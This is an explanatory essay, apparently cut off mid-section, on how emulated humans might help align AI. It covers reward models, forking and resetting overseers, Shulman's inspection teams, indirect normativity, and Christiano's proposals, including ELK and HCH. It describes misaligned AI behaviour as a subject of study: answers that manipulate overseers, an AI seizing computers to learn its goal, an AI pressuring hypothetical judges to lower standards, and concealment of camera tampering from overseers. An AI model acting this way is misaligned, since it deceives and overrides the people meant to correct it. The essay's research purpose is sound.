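# Alignment methods open to emulated humans but not to biological ones

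## Emulated humans, and how people's judgements train AI

A brain emulation is a software model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has made one of a human being. The idea is relevant to AI safety because people's judgements are already used to train AI systems. Developers ask people which of two answers is better, then adjust the system to give more answers of the kind people prefer. An emulated person could make these judgements too. Her operators could also do things that are impossible with a living judge, such as running ten copies of her at once, reading the activity of every neuron in the model, or returning her to the state she was in that morning. Some writers think these operations would help people train AI to act on human values.

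*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, defines a simulation as a model that gives the same outputs as its target from the same inputs, by whatever means. An emulation must also produce those outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. In the report's example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would most likely invent an answer. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. The difference matters for anyone who wants a person's judgement on new kinds of case, because an imitation of that person's past judgements is most likely to fail there.

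### An overseer's working day

In an invented case, a pharmacist named Dagny left her brain to a laboratory, which scanned it after her death and now runs the emulation. She works as an overseer, which means her judgements decide what an AI learns in training. The AI answers questions about medicines.

At eight in the morning the operators save Dagny's complete state, down to the strength of each connection between neurons. This is a snapshot, and they can start her again from it at any time. At nine she reads two answers to a patient who wants to take ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets, and she picks the second. The operators want to know how firm that choice is, so they start four more Dagnys from the snapshot. Each of these is a fork: she remembers everything Dagny remembered at eight, and from then on she has her own experiences. Two of them read the answers in reverse order, and two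 read them after an hour of dull paperwork. The operators have to vary something because a fork with exactly the same inputs and random numbers would repeat the original's choice. The computer logs the activity of every modelled neuron in all five Dagnys, and this log is the full recording. A readout is a number computed from the recording and taken as a measure of what Dagny values.

In the afternoon the AI spends three hours talking her into approving a dose that she would have rejected at breakfast. At six the operators reset her to the eight o'clock snapshot, which leaves her with no trace of the conversation or the rest of the day. They still have the recording, so they can study how the AI persuaded her. But unless they also saved her at five, nobody can ask the version of Dagny who was persuaded whether she minded.

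### Training on human judgement

The AI in the example is a designed AI, meaning that engineers built and trained it rather than copying it from a person's brain. An emulation would start out with the motives of the person it was copied from, which is why Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) described emulation as a possible source of software that is "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains". The developers of a designed AI have to give it goals, and the alignment problem is the difficulty of giving it the goals they actually mean. Nobody has managed to write down what people value precisely enough to program it. Testing is of limited help, because a system can pass every test by learning something that merely coincides with the developers' aim on those tests. On most easy questions, a medicines AI that had learned to reassure patients would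 behave just like one that had learned to inform them.

So developers fall back on people's ability to recognise good behaviour when they see it. They take a language model that has already learned to write by predicting text, and have it produce two answers to one question. An overseer picks the better answer. They repeat this for thousands of questions. Training will produce far more answers than anyone could read, however, so the developers use the overseers' choices to build a substitute judge, the reward model. This second model reads an answer and returns a score, r. In the usual formula, the predicted chance that the overseer prefers answer A to answer B is

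P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

The chance is 50% if the scores are equal, about 73% if A leads by 1, and about 95% if A leads by 3. The developers adjust the reward model until its predictions fit the overseers' choices.

Then they optimise the AI against the reward model. The AI writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training procedure repeatedly shifts the AI's parameters a little towards whatever scored well. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score when the AI drifts far from the model they started with, because a measure tends to stop tracking what it measured once something is optimised against it (Goodhart's law). Developers now also let AI models make many of the comparisons, but human judgement still enters through the instructions those models follow.

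The reward model learns Dagny's mistakes as readily as her good judgements, and optimisation then favours the answers that score well because of those mistakes.

### How the human part fails

The simplest problem is that there are too few judgements. Dagny can compare perhaps sixty pairs on a good day, and the reward model's scores for questions unlike the ones in those pairs are guesses.

The judgements Dagny does make contain three kinds of error. A shared bias is an error common to nearly all people, such as the tendency to rate a confident answer above a hesitant one that is just as correct. Hiring more judges only reproduces it. A personal bias belongs to one person and recurs in their judgements. Dagny distrusts a certain painkiller because her brother once reacted badly to it, so she marks down every answer that recommends it. Momentary noise varies from one occasion to the next, as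 when she picks one answer at ten o'clock and the other at three for no reason anyone could give. Averaging many of her judgements would shrink the noise but leave both biases unchanged.

Two more failures get worse as the AI gets more capable. The first is that some answers are too hard for people to judge. Dagny cannot tell a sound 300-page analysis of how a new drug interacts with forty others from one with a fatal error on page 212. She will still choose, based on the layout, the tone and whether the summary seems sensible, and the reward model will learn to score layout and tone. The second is manipulation, in which an answer wins her approval by exploiting her weaknesses rather than by being good. This can happen without anyone intending it. A bad answer that flatters her into approving it gets the same score as a good one, so if exploiting her weaknesses is easier than answering well,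 training will tend to produce manipulative answers.

### What emulation would add

There are three proposals for using emulated overseers, and they bear on different failures. Biological people can already do a version of each.

| Proposal | Failures it might reduce | What biological people can already do | What emulation would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the judge | Too few judgements; momentary noise; some cases too large for one judge | Answer the same question again some weeks later | As many judges as the computers can run, all starting from one state, none remembering an earlier answer |
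| Using recorded brain states as a training signal | Too few judgements, since each would carry more information; shared and personal bias, if a readout can show what she values apart from what she says | Undergo a brain scan | The state of every modelled neuron at every moment |
| Experimenting on overseers whom operators can restore | Manipulation | Join a randomised trial | One person, in one state, both with and without the manipulation, and a reset afterwards |

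The gap between the third and fourth columns varies by row. A biological pharmacist who answers the same question twice may remember her first answer, and she has lived through the weeks in between. But people quickly forget short, dull comparisons, so for those a fork gives only a slightly cleaner repeat.

Brain scans capture far less than a full recording of an emulation would. Functional MRI, the usual method, follows slow changes in blood flow and averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a study that used thin silicon probes during surgery to record individual neurons, but it followed only up to about 100 of the brain's roughly 86 billion at once, typically for ten to twenty minutes. A full recording would cover everything in the model, although somebody would still have to work out which parts relate to values.

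A randomised trial can expose one group to a persuasive AI, leave another group alone, and compare the averages. This can show that the AI changes people's judgements, but not how it affected one particular judge, because the same person can't be observed both with and without the conversation. Forking an emulated human such as Dagny, and letting only one fork talk to the AI, would come as close to that comparison as anything could. The trial also leaves its participants with whatever the AI persuaded them of, which limits what an ethics committee will allow.

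All of these additional methods depend on operators being able to read the whole state of the software, copy it and write it back. Even reading the whole state is difficult with a biological brain.

### Brain emulation in 2025 and 2026

Emulating a brain takes recordings of its activity, a map of its wiring (a connectome) and a model that uses both. Researchers have not yet combined these convincingly for any animal. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of its wiring since 1986, but they can record only about half of its neurons at once. According to the 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the most advanced simulation of the whole worm reproduces basic movement but cannot learn, and it does not model any individual worm.

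Brain mapping has progressed furthest in the fruit fly. A consortium completed the wiring of a female's brain in 2024. In June 2026 a team led from Harvard and Princeton published the first map of an adult fly's brain and nerve cord together, about 160,000 neurons, as SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly* reported. Biologists at the Janelia Research Campus and computer scientists at Google have mapped a male. Researchers quoted in The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain* want many more maps, because two are too few to show how much brains vary within a species. Anyone hoping to emulate a particular individual needs to know how large that variation is.

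In the preprint *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) turned the female and male maps into networks of simple spiking neurons and connected them to simulated bodies. Sugar on the mouthparts made the proboscis extend in all five runs for each fly. The legs resisted a push, and in the male network an approaching disc set off a take-off signal. Neither fly could stand up, walk on six legs or fly stably until Muñoz Arias added engineered controllers, which the network could then steer. Such additions can make a model look more capable than it is. When Muñoz Arias rebuilt another group's simulated fly, which navigated by smell, the navigation came from a hand-written rule that used one number from the network.

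In one of the control experiments, shuffling the connections across the whole nervous system eliminated the feeding response, but shuffling them only among neurons of the same type left it intact. The response therefore depends on wiring between cell types, and reproducing it is no evidence that a model has captured an individual fly. Dagny's distrust of that painkiller presumably depends on much finer detail.

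Researchers have imaged the whole brain of the larval zebrafish finely enough to see synapses, the junctions between neurons, but are still correcting the tracing. They can also record activity across about 80% of it, more than in any other animal. The largest piece of mouse brain with a dense map is a cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the whole. Mouse simulations are far bigger. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a model of the cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, which ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku in 2025. The model's builders used reference databases, so it represents mouse cortex in general.

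Emulating a human brain is much further off. The largest human sample mapped in enough detail to show synapses is again about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of a brain, and came from a patient's epilepsy surgery. It contains about 16,000 cells, of which experts had fully checked 104 when the data came out, spending more than three and a half hours on each. Computing power is a smaller obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a simulation with all 86 billion neurons that ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, but its builders had to estimate the wiring from MRI scans. The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* reports that researchers led by Ruohan Zhang at the University of Warwick also consider measurement the main barrier. Mapping at this resolution destroys the tissue, so no one can map a living person's brain and then compare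 the result with that person. A Stanford initiative announced in November 2026 plans to train a "digital twin" of the human brain on five years of new data, though The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes doubts about its feasibility. A model that learns to predict brain data need not reproduce the processes that cause them, so it might count as a simulation rather than an emulation.

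Most models also leave out learning, because they hold the strengths of their connections fixed. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that an emulation frozen in this way might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. That could be long enough to compare two short answers, but not for Dagny's day, since by the afternoon she would have no memory of the morning. Nor could anyone use her to study three hours of persuasion.

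Maximilian Schons, a co-author of the 2025 survey, gave a rough forecast in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*. If researchers first succeed with a brain of under a million neurons, he would expect a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and the first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He added that the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. Researchers disagree about whether emulation could arrive before advanced designed AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* finds essentially no overlap between forecasts for the two, while researcher David Dalrymple's plan, debated in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, aims for human uploads before 2040 if funding is unlimited.

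## The case that emulated people could build safer AI

In 2011 Anna Salamon presented *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, joint work with Carl Shulman arguing that emulated people might build artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking) more safely than biological people would. Both had ties to the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Emulated researchers could design AI sooner than biological ones, so Salamon expected a world with emulations to move on to designed AI unless research somehow stopped for good. She asked whether that AI would be more likely to turn out well than if biological people built it.

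In the abstract *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon proposed three ways emulation could make AI safer. Psychology could help people choose whom to emulate and design institutions for the emulations in advance. Many fast copies could monitor later, less humanlike AI. Fast emulated researchers could also do more thinking as they designed that AI, and so rely less on brute computing power. In an informal poll at the 2009 Singularity Summit, the vast majority of workshop participants thought emulation would make the arrival of AGI safer, though probably few of them were neutral.

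Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that emulations might generally think about 1,000 times faster than biological people. Much of the case relies on this estimate. But operators could save, copy and test an emulated mind no matter how fast it ran, and biological people lack these methods.

### Choosing and testing the builders

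Before running any emulations, the organisers could choose candidates for honesty and steadiness and write the rules the emulations would work under. Salamon wanted these institutions to be incentive compatible, meaning that each member does best for herself by doing what the rules intend. Suppose the rules pay two copies of Dagny, the pharmacist, for every mistake they find in each other's work. Anyone who has managed people can guess that the copies might agree to invent mistakes so that both get paid, and can fix the rule before it matters. Nobody has that kind of experience with the motives of an AI that does not exist yet.

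Eth adds that psychiatrists could screen emulations for antisocial tendencies. Brains also tolerate small injuries, so minor errors in an emulation might do little harm. Turchin suggests in an undated working draft, *First human upload as AI Nanny*, that a candidate could spend years studying moral philosophy, programming and AI safety before the scan.

The choice of whom to emulate might be narrow at first. Since the mapping destroys the brain, the earliest candidates would be dead, dying or unusually willing to take risks, and a taste for risk is a poor trait in someone building safer AI. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, notes that an emulation might need higher fidelity to inherit a person's values than to do useful work. Developers could therefore have a profitable emulation before they had a trustworthy one. In an interview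 summarised in Wiley's *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (2019), Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, said he suspected that operators might gain some advantage by removing part of an emulation's humanity, and so end up with highly capable minds that are not quite human. Psychologists' knowledge of people would be a poor guide to such minds.

Most of the methods so far are ones a careful employer uses, but emulation also lets operators reset a person to an earlier state. Salamon thought operators could make behaviour far more predictable than any human organisation has managed by repeatedly testing a person from the same starting state and then placing that person in a carefully defined role. She compared the result to the Panopticon, a prison design in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching, and admitted the image was dystopian.

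In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) described how operators could test some copies of a saved emulation to learn what to expect from the rest. The copies would all start with the same loyalties, so operators could put a few through exhaustive psychological testing and staged situations, and also observe their software directly.

An employer can test a biological pharmacist with a fake bribe perhaps once, because afterwards she will be on her guard. From one snapshot of Dagny, the operators could start 300 forks and offer each a differently staged bribe, and none would know about the others. If every fork refused, the operators could be about 95% confident that she would take a bribe of that kind less than 1% of the time, by the standard statistical rule of dividing 3 by the number of trials. They would then start the working copies from the same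 snapshot, so the result would apply to exactly the person doing the work.

The 1% figure applies only to bribes like the staged ones. It may be too low even for those, because Dagny knows how operators treat emulations and may suspect a test. A reset would erase her memory of any particular test but not that suspicion. If the tests miss a weakness, every working copy has it, whereas the weaknesses of 300 biological staff would at least differ from person to person.

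An emulated person would also change with experience, so she would no longer be the person who was tested. Shulman proposed that copies consent in advance to being deleted after a limited time, before their values could diverge much, and that fresh copies replace them. Salamon thought moral objections might prevent the testing altogether, and those objections apply more strongly to the deletion.

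### Workers who start fresh

Shulman also suggested using snapshots to get more work out of emulations. People work much better at some times than at others, depending on sleep, distraction and boredom. Operators could save an emulation regularly, find the state in which she worked best, and start a copy from it for each short task. He guessed that this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. For longer jobs, she would first learn the background, then operators would take a new snapshot and give each copy part of the work.

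This fits the monitoring in Salamon's abstract well. A Dagny who reads AI transcripts for eight hours will have stopped paying attention by the sixth. Operators could instead start a fresh copy from her eight o'clock snapshot for each transcript. But the copies would miss what she might have learned by reading many transcripts in a row, for example, that the AI gives the same odd excuse in each.

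Shulman's most unusual proposal is a way for two countries that distrust each other to verify an agreement not to develop some dangerous technology. Neither wants the other's inspectors in its laboratories, because inspectors looking for violations would also see everything else. So each country contributes copies of its own trusted emulation to a joint inspection team, which runs inside open-source software that protects it from tampering. All the members can check the same sensory feeds, and each can independently alert the outside world. The team may send only short, public messages, which leaves little room for hidden codes. Operators regularly reset the inspectors so that they cannot carry secrets home.

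Rival AI developers could use the same arrangement to check each other's safety work without exposing trade secrets. Biological inspectors can't offer this because they can't promise to forget what they see. The weak point is the protective software. A host who broke it could copy the inspectors, rehearse a deception on the copies until it worked, and then use it once on the official team.

Shulman called a group of copies who are willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims a superorganism. He thought competition would favour such groups, and that they could fill a bureaucracy, army and police force with copies that never drift from their original views. These copies could uphold a liberal constitution or a permanent dictatorship equally well. The technique works the same whether the people choosing whom to copy are good or bad, so he wanted the earliest emulations to be carefully selected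 and tested.

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values are harder to maintain than Shulman supposed. In nature and in human organisations, values tend to be much more similar within one brain or team than across a species or nation. Copies that adapt to different jobs may be impossible to merge back into one mind, so an organisation that always restarts from a single version would innovate less. Evolution has already adapted people for loyal teamwork, and Hanson suspected that pushing minds further in that direction would reduce other abilities, such as mental agility. He thought that property rights, contracts and trade could achieve most of the same coordination cheaply. Emulated people could even agree, before being copied, that their copies' lives would end when the copies could no longer pay for them.

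Most of this counts against superorganisms the size of a civilisation. A few thousand overseers from one snapshot are closer to a case Hanson accepted, in which workers copied from one intensely trained emulation find it somewhat easier to agree on values. His point about innovation does apply to them, because the overseers of a new kind of AI would need to learn from it, and every reset to the tested state discards what they learned.

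### What survives at human speed

Salamon drew an argument from the nuclear arms race, in which the United States was about four years ahead of the next country to build an atomic bomb. If a project with a similar lead had emulations running 1,000 times faster than people, she said, they would have four thousand subjective years for careful safety work. That figure probably overstates the benefit, because Turchin estimates that running an emulation 1,000 times faster raises its performance only by about the logarithm of 1,000, which is roughly 7 if he means the natural logarithm.

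Speed could also encourage emulated researchers to replace brute-force computing with thought. If an experiment kept a large computer busy for 30 days, a researcher running at 1,000 times human speed would experience the wait as 82 years, so she would have a strong reason to work out the theory first. According to the reading group's summary, Bostrom makes a related point in *Superintelligence*, that abundant computing power lets people build machine intelligence with less understanding, which probably makes it more dangerous. A thousand copies at normal speed would also do about 82 years of thinking in those 30 days, but in parallel. They could check a thousand separate ideas, but would do much worse at a proof in which each step depends on the one before. Researchers could also use the extra thinking to find faster ways to train AI by brute force instead of working on theory.

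Monitoring AI depends less on emulations running faster than humans, because most of the work consists of reading many separate records, which copies can divide among themselves. Human-speed monitors would still fail where an AI does harm in seconds and someone has to step in. Copies would also supply much of the extra feedback that Eth expects from faster emulations for training AI systems to learn human values from people's reactions. Another idea Eth discusses is to connect an AI to a person's nervous system so that it carries out her wishes. Engineers would find it much easier to connect an AI to a virtual brain than to a living one, whatever the emulation's speed, but a slow person would still hold back a fast AI.

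Choosing candidates, testing forks and inspecting without remembering do not depend on speed, and neither do Salamon's social arguments. She thought emulated people might take the long view because they could live indefinitely, and might take new risks seriously because they had already seen one radical technology arrive. These are guesses about character, and a person who had come through one upheaval well might equally become complacent about the next.

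### The second transition

Bostrom's main objection in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* applies even if emulations are fairly safe. He argues that designed AI would eventually be more powerful, because the structure of the brain limits what an emulation can become. Humanity would therefore have to get through the arrival of emulation and then that of advanced designed AI. If designed AI came first and went well, emulation would add no comparable danger later.

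His argument can be written as a comparison. Let e be the chance that the arrival of emulation ends in catastrophe, b the chance that designed AI does if biological people build it, and m the same chance if emulated people build it. Emulation first is safer only if

(1 − e) × (1 − m) > 1 − b

If b is 20% and e is 5%, m has to be below about 16%. If e is 10%, m has to be below about 11%, so emulated builders would need to cut the risk nearly in half to break even. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

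Eth thinks e is small because about seven billion beings with human-level intelligence already existed in 2017, and none had taken over the world. Improving a messy brain would also be slow, giving people time to stop a dangerous emulation. Eth expects m to be well below b because builders could upload people who are both intelligent and ethical. If such a team could not align a designed AI, a biological team would be even less likely to succeed.

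According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom gives several reasons why the transition to AI might be safer if emulation came first. He expects it to be less explosive if the world already contains many fast emulations. People would probably find an AI easier to control if it were not so far ahead of them, and the group that led in emulation might have a longer, quieter period in which to build AI. He judges that emulation probably reduces the risk of the first transition, but that the total risk of both is unclear. He thinks promoting emulation is more attractive for someone who doubts that biological people will solve the control problem.

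Without speed or enhancement, Eth's superior team consists of ordinary able people with some unusual methods, so the gap between m and b has to come from those methods.

Turchin would avoid the second transition by using the first emulation as a global police force that stops anyone from building superintelligent AI. But this plan would give one person, copied many times, more power than anyone has ever had, and Turchin himself lists hunger for power among the ways an emulated person might fail.

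Competition could also change emulated people before they built any AI. Salamon warned that emulations competing for work might lose the values that made them attractive as builders, and cited Bostrom (2004). *The Future of Human Evolution* describes dystopias in which evolution keeps producing complex, intelligent organisation while much of what people care about disappears. Shulman explained how this could happen. If emulations earn barely enough to pay for their computers, a firm that refuses a risky alteration to its workers' minds goes bankrupt, while a firm that accepts it survives with workers who are more productive and slightly less human.

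Eth reports a milder prediction from Hanson's *The Age of Em*. The market would select emulations for profitability, and Hanson expects most of them to be smarter, more patient, less prone to mistakes and perhaps more law-abiding than most people now. But firms under that much competitive pressure might also race to build designed AI and treat safeguards as optional.

### Research that also feeds brain-like AI

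Salamon was least sure whether anyone could make emulation come first. Emulation needs fast computers, brain imaging and computational neuroscience (the study of how brains process information), and progress in all three would also speed up AI that borrows general principles from the brain without copying anyone. Eth, following Bostrom, ranks this brain-like AI as more dangerous than either emulation or designed AI. It would be as messy as a brain, so engineers would struggle to give it chosen goals, yet it would lack a person's compassion. A graph of expected safety against similarity to the brain is J-shaped, falling from designed AI to brain-like AI and then rising steeply for emulation. A programme that aimed for emulation but stopped early would leave the world with brain-like AI.

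Eth's remedy is to fund nanoscale probes that record activity inside and around synapses in a living brain, because this tool would help emulation most. Eth believes that emulation probably needs such detail, while brain-like AI could manage with general principles. Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote a 2008 roadmap for emulation, thought that automated scanning of dead tissue, combined with experiments on neurons, might be enough. If they are right, the probes matter much less. Sandberg also discussed the problem with the neuroscientist Randal Koene at the 2019 workshop that Wiley summarised. They concluded that emulation research might not help AI much, because it depends more on copying low-level processes in neurons than on understanding the brain's algorithms. However, AI researchers might not need that understanding, since they could train a network directly on large recordings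 of brain activity.

Turchin replies that the neural networks behind current AI are already messy and somewhat brain-like, so further progress toward brain-like AI adds less danger than it once would have. That weakens the objection to emulation research, but it also means that designed AI is far ahead. If designed AI arrives first, emulated people might still help oversee its successors, but they won't have built the first one.

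## The case for defining an AI's goals by an emulated person's judgement

If designed AI arrives before emulation, no emulated researchers will be around to build it. Developers could still define its goal by an emulated person's judgement, because a goal can refer to that judgement without anyone running the emulation. They might tell an AI to do whatever Dagny, the pharmacist, would conclude it should do if she thought for long enough in good conditions. They would have to describe Dagny and the conditions exactly, but they wouldn't need a computer that could run her.

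Bostrom named this approach indirect normativity. Developers specify an AI's values by reference to, for example, what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions, as EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* has it, and never write the values down. In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* the idea takes one line, in which w is a possible world and U(w), its utility, is a number for how good it is:

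U(w) = how good I would judge w to be after an idealised process of reflection

The AI would then choose the action with the highest expected U, which is the average of U over the worlds the action might lead to, weighted by their probabilities. The line doesn't specify who "I" is or what happens during the reflection.

### Christiano's 2012 proposal

In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), tried to fill in both. He did not think he had solved the problem of controlling AI, but as far as he knew, he had written the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

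The definition starts from a record of one person, including images of her brain and her responses to what she sees and hears. The researchers then describe a search through every possible program for the simplest one that fits the record. The program this search would find is called H, and it stands for the person. Nobody has the computing power to run the search, but its description is short and exact.

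Next, H gets a computer, T, with no limits on speed or memory. In the discussion under his forum post *Formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano said that the textbook definition of a Turing machine would do for T, or a formal specification of Python with unlimited memory. T isn't intelligent and only runs what H types into it. H could get stuck forever by starting a program that never finishes. A fixed limit on running time, say a million years, would prevent this, but it would also rule out the arbitrarily long programs that Christiano wanted H to be able to run eventually.

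H then has as long as she likes to work out what is good. Christiano expected that she would first create pleasant surroundings, and then a community to work with, made up of copies of herself, emulations of other people, or people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth. U is the output they give T when they finish.

The output could be a function that scores every possible world. Christiano instead had in mind a single number that the AI tries to make as high as it can. The people in the definition have an unlimited computer, so they could simulate the AI and set the number according to what it does. This would give them detailed control over the AI. For example, they could reward it for replacing itself with a very different and better design, which they might only think of after centuries of work.

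Christiano's H need not be an emulation in the strict sense. A program fitted only to Dagny's behaviour would be a simulation, and might give wrong answers to the unfamiliar questions that H is supposed to settle. The brain images are meant to narrow the search to programs that work as her brain does, but nobody knows how detailed the images would have to be. The project therefore needs much less than a working emulation, but it still depends on brain measurement.

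### Reasoning about an answer that nobody computes

A goal may be useful even if evaluating it would take unlimited computing. The blog post *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares such a goal to the number of primes below 2^(2^100). That number is exactly defined, though no computer will ever do the count. Mathematicians can still estimate it well, because the prime number theorem implies that about one in 9 × 10^29 of the numbers below that limit is prime, and anyone can see that the count is more than a billion.

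An AI could know things about U in the same way. It cannot find out what Dagny would conclude after five hundred years with an unlimited computer, but it can be nearly certain that she would not want it to poison her customers. Christiano argued that an AI that can carry out any reasoning people can will avoid whatever people can already tell would be bad according to U, such as torture. Where people are unsure about U, the AI could be unsure too, and act cautiously.

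One commenter used a thought experiment to challenge the "if". Suppose the developers replace the record of the person's brain with a cryptographic hash of it, a short string from which nobody can recover the original except by trying every possibility. They add an instruction to first search for the record that produces this string. The new definition formally picks out the same person and the same U. People would still know that U condemns torture, because they know where the string came from. An AI with only the formal definition could not work that out, because the string would look like noise to it. Brain images might not be much better if the AI cannot yet interpret them.

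Christiano's original post had offered a fallback for an AI that could not do this reasoning itself. The AI could notice that people predict each other well, and then either borrow their methods or ask them. The commenter rejected this too, arguing that the AI would first need a usable model of a human being, and that it was hard to see what it could ask, given that nobody can define "torture" formally.

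I think the fallback is now more convincing than the objection. Language models have since learned a lot about what people approve of from ordinary text, with no formal definitions, so an AI able to get into trouble would probably also know that people object to torture. But it would know this from people's present opinions. Christiano's proposal matters most where five centuries of thought would change those opinions, and there the AI has much less evidence of what people would think.

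The AI might also use force to improve its estimate of U. If learning more about U takes more computing power, an AI that cares only about U has a reason to seize all the computers it can before it knows how much U values the people who own them. Another commenter thought an AI capable of taking over could also work out that it should do so without destroying anything. That seems likely if it already understands roughly what U is. Christiano himself wrote that nobody would want to run an AI with these values, but that specifying them precisely let people state their objections precisely.

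### Influence on the person in the definition

An AI that aims for a high score can try to get one by improving the world or by making the people who set the score easier to please. It could do the second even if these people are hypothetical, because they might simulate the AI to see what it does. An AI that reasons about them could then choose its behaviour for its effect on them, for instance by being the sort of AI that will do nothing useful unless they lower their standards. One commenter came to think this counted strongly against indirect normativity in any form.

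Another answered that the AI has no influence over people who don't look at it. The people inside the definition would have to keep the AI out, whereas the usual worry is about keeping an AI inside a box. They would receive no input from the AI and would hand over their result without observing it. They would also have to avoid building dangerous AIs of their own on T, which is the problem Christiano's readers were originally trying to solve.

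The blind version gives up the detailed control that made a single number attractive. A possible compromise is for the people to start out sealed off and simulate the AI only once they understand enough to do so safely. The scheme's safety would then depend on their judging that moment correctly, and they would have had a very long time to prepare.

### A person alone with an unlimited computer

Other objections concern what centuries of reflection would do to anyone. One commenter imagined being kidnapped, shut in a box and told to spend his life answering a moral question. He expected that a prisoner would grow resentful, might develop a mental illness after ten years, and might give the wrong answer out of spite. An exact emulation of the prisoner would do the same.

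Christiano replied that an unlimited computer makes this a very different box, because H can give herself comfort and company. This helps with loneliness but raises other problems. With complete control over her surroundings, H can make herself blissfully content and never work on the question. Small early choices about those surroundings could also send her thinking in very different directions. To have company, she has to emulate other people and organise them into a society that stays sane and productive for centuries, and she has to start this work alone. Christiano also worried that H would soon realise she was in a hypothetical situation, since no real computer is infinitely fast, and that this might change her views on how much people in hypothetical situations matter.

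She might also turn out to be selfish, or conclude that selfishness is correct. Then she would have the AI serve her and her simulated friends and leave nothing for the biological people who built it.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* raises a subtler difficulty, which is deciding what the model of the person should include. Its author is less charitable when hungry, so a good model might leave hunger out. But people probably feel for others who suffer partly because they can suffer themselves, so perhaps the model should include hunger and H should make decisions only after eating. Such choices look like engineering choices but are moral ones, as is the choice of how long H should reflect. The paper also objects to one person's brain deciding for everyone, and prefers Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of coherent extrapolated volition, in which the AI acts on what people in general would want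 if they knew more and had thought longer.

These choices would matter less if all reasonable starting points led to the same conclusions. Dagny distrusts a certain painkiller because of what happened to her brother, and a few centuries of studying the trial data should correct that. We don't know whether reflection would also remove differences of temperament or religion. If it wouldn't, the AI would optimize a slightly wrong U as far as it could, which can lead to very bad outcomes.

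### The 2021 version

Christiano came back to the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report that he and colleagues at ARC published in 2021. The report is mainly about how to train an AI to tell its overseers what it knows. An AI may know, for example, that a burglar has tampered with the camera guarding a diamond, and overseers who don't know this will approve a plan that they would otherwise reject. In an appendix, Christiano and his colleagues use the AI's answers to define a utility function.

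The new definition uses a chain of real people instead of one person with an unlimited computer. Dagny can judge reasonably well whether next month is going as it should. She cannot judge the state of the world in three hundred years, but she can name someone she trusts to judge a little further ahead than she can. The obvious candidate is herself a month from now, provided that the AI has kept her safe and let her think. That later Dagny can name someone in turn. After many steps, the chain reaches people who understand the distant future well enough to have opinions about it, and today's Dagny adopts their opinions because each person in the chain trusted the next.

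Christiano later gave two reasons for the change. First, he had accepted that an AI able to acquire power might still be unable to reason about the abstract 2012 definition. The new definition requires the AI to predict how people would answer questions and what will happen in the world, and any AI that seeks power must be good at predicting what will happen. Second, he worried that hypothetical people whose lives are so unlike real ones might reach bad conclusions. The people in the new chain live in the real world, protected by their AI, and ideally none of them could tell that they were part of a definition. They may hand questions to an emulation but don't have to.

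This method protects against manipulation by scoring a possible future on what the people in it would ask for and whether the AI could deliver it, without asking them to rate their whole situation. Suppose that in one future the AI has neglected to secure enough electricity, and the people there ask for a hospital that it cannot power. That future scores badly, so the AI avoids it by securing the electricity at the start. The score doesn't depend on the people noticing the AI's mistake, and talking them into contentment wouldn't raise it.

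The scheme breaks down when later people notice an early mistake. If they report it, the AI will choose a different path and they will never have existed, so they have a reason to claim that nothing went wrong. Christiano said it was unclear how to handle this, and thought many other ways of defining values had a worse version of the same problem.

His colleagues had also moved away from replacing people's thinking with a calculation. In *How is ARC planning to use ELK?*, someone answering for ARC said they would be happy with AI that gives people time, space and safety to work out what they want, and that every proposal they had seen for AI to take over moral deliberation had seemed really bad to them.

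### A person who can consult copies of herself

Between the 2012 and 2021 versions, Christiano worked on a different idealisation called HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". HCH is a person who answers a question in a limited time and may put smaller questions to copies of herself, each of whom may do the same, without end. In symbols, let A₀(q) be the person's answer to question q after an hour alone, and let Aₙ₊₁(q) be her answer after an hour in which she can send questions to Aₙ. HCH is the limit of Aₙ as n grows, if that limit exists.

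Suppose Dagny is asked whether a 300-page analysis of how a new drug interacts with forty others is sound. She could not judge this alone, but she is allowed two levels of copies.

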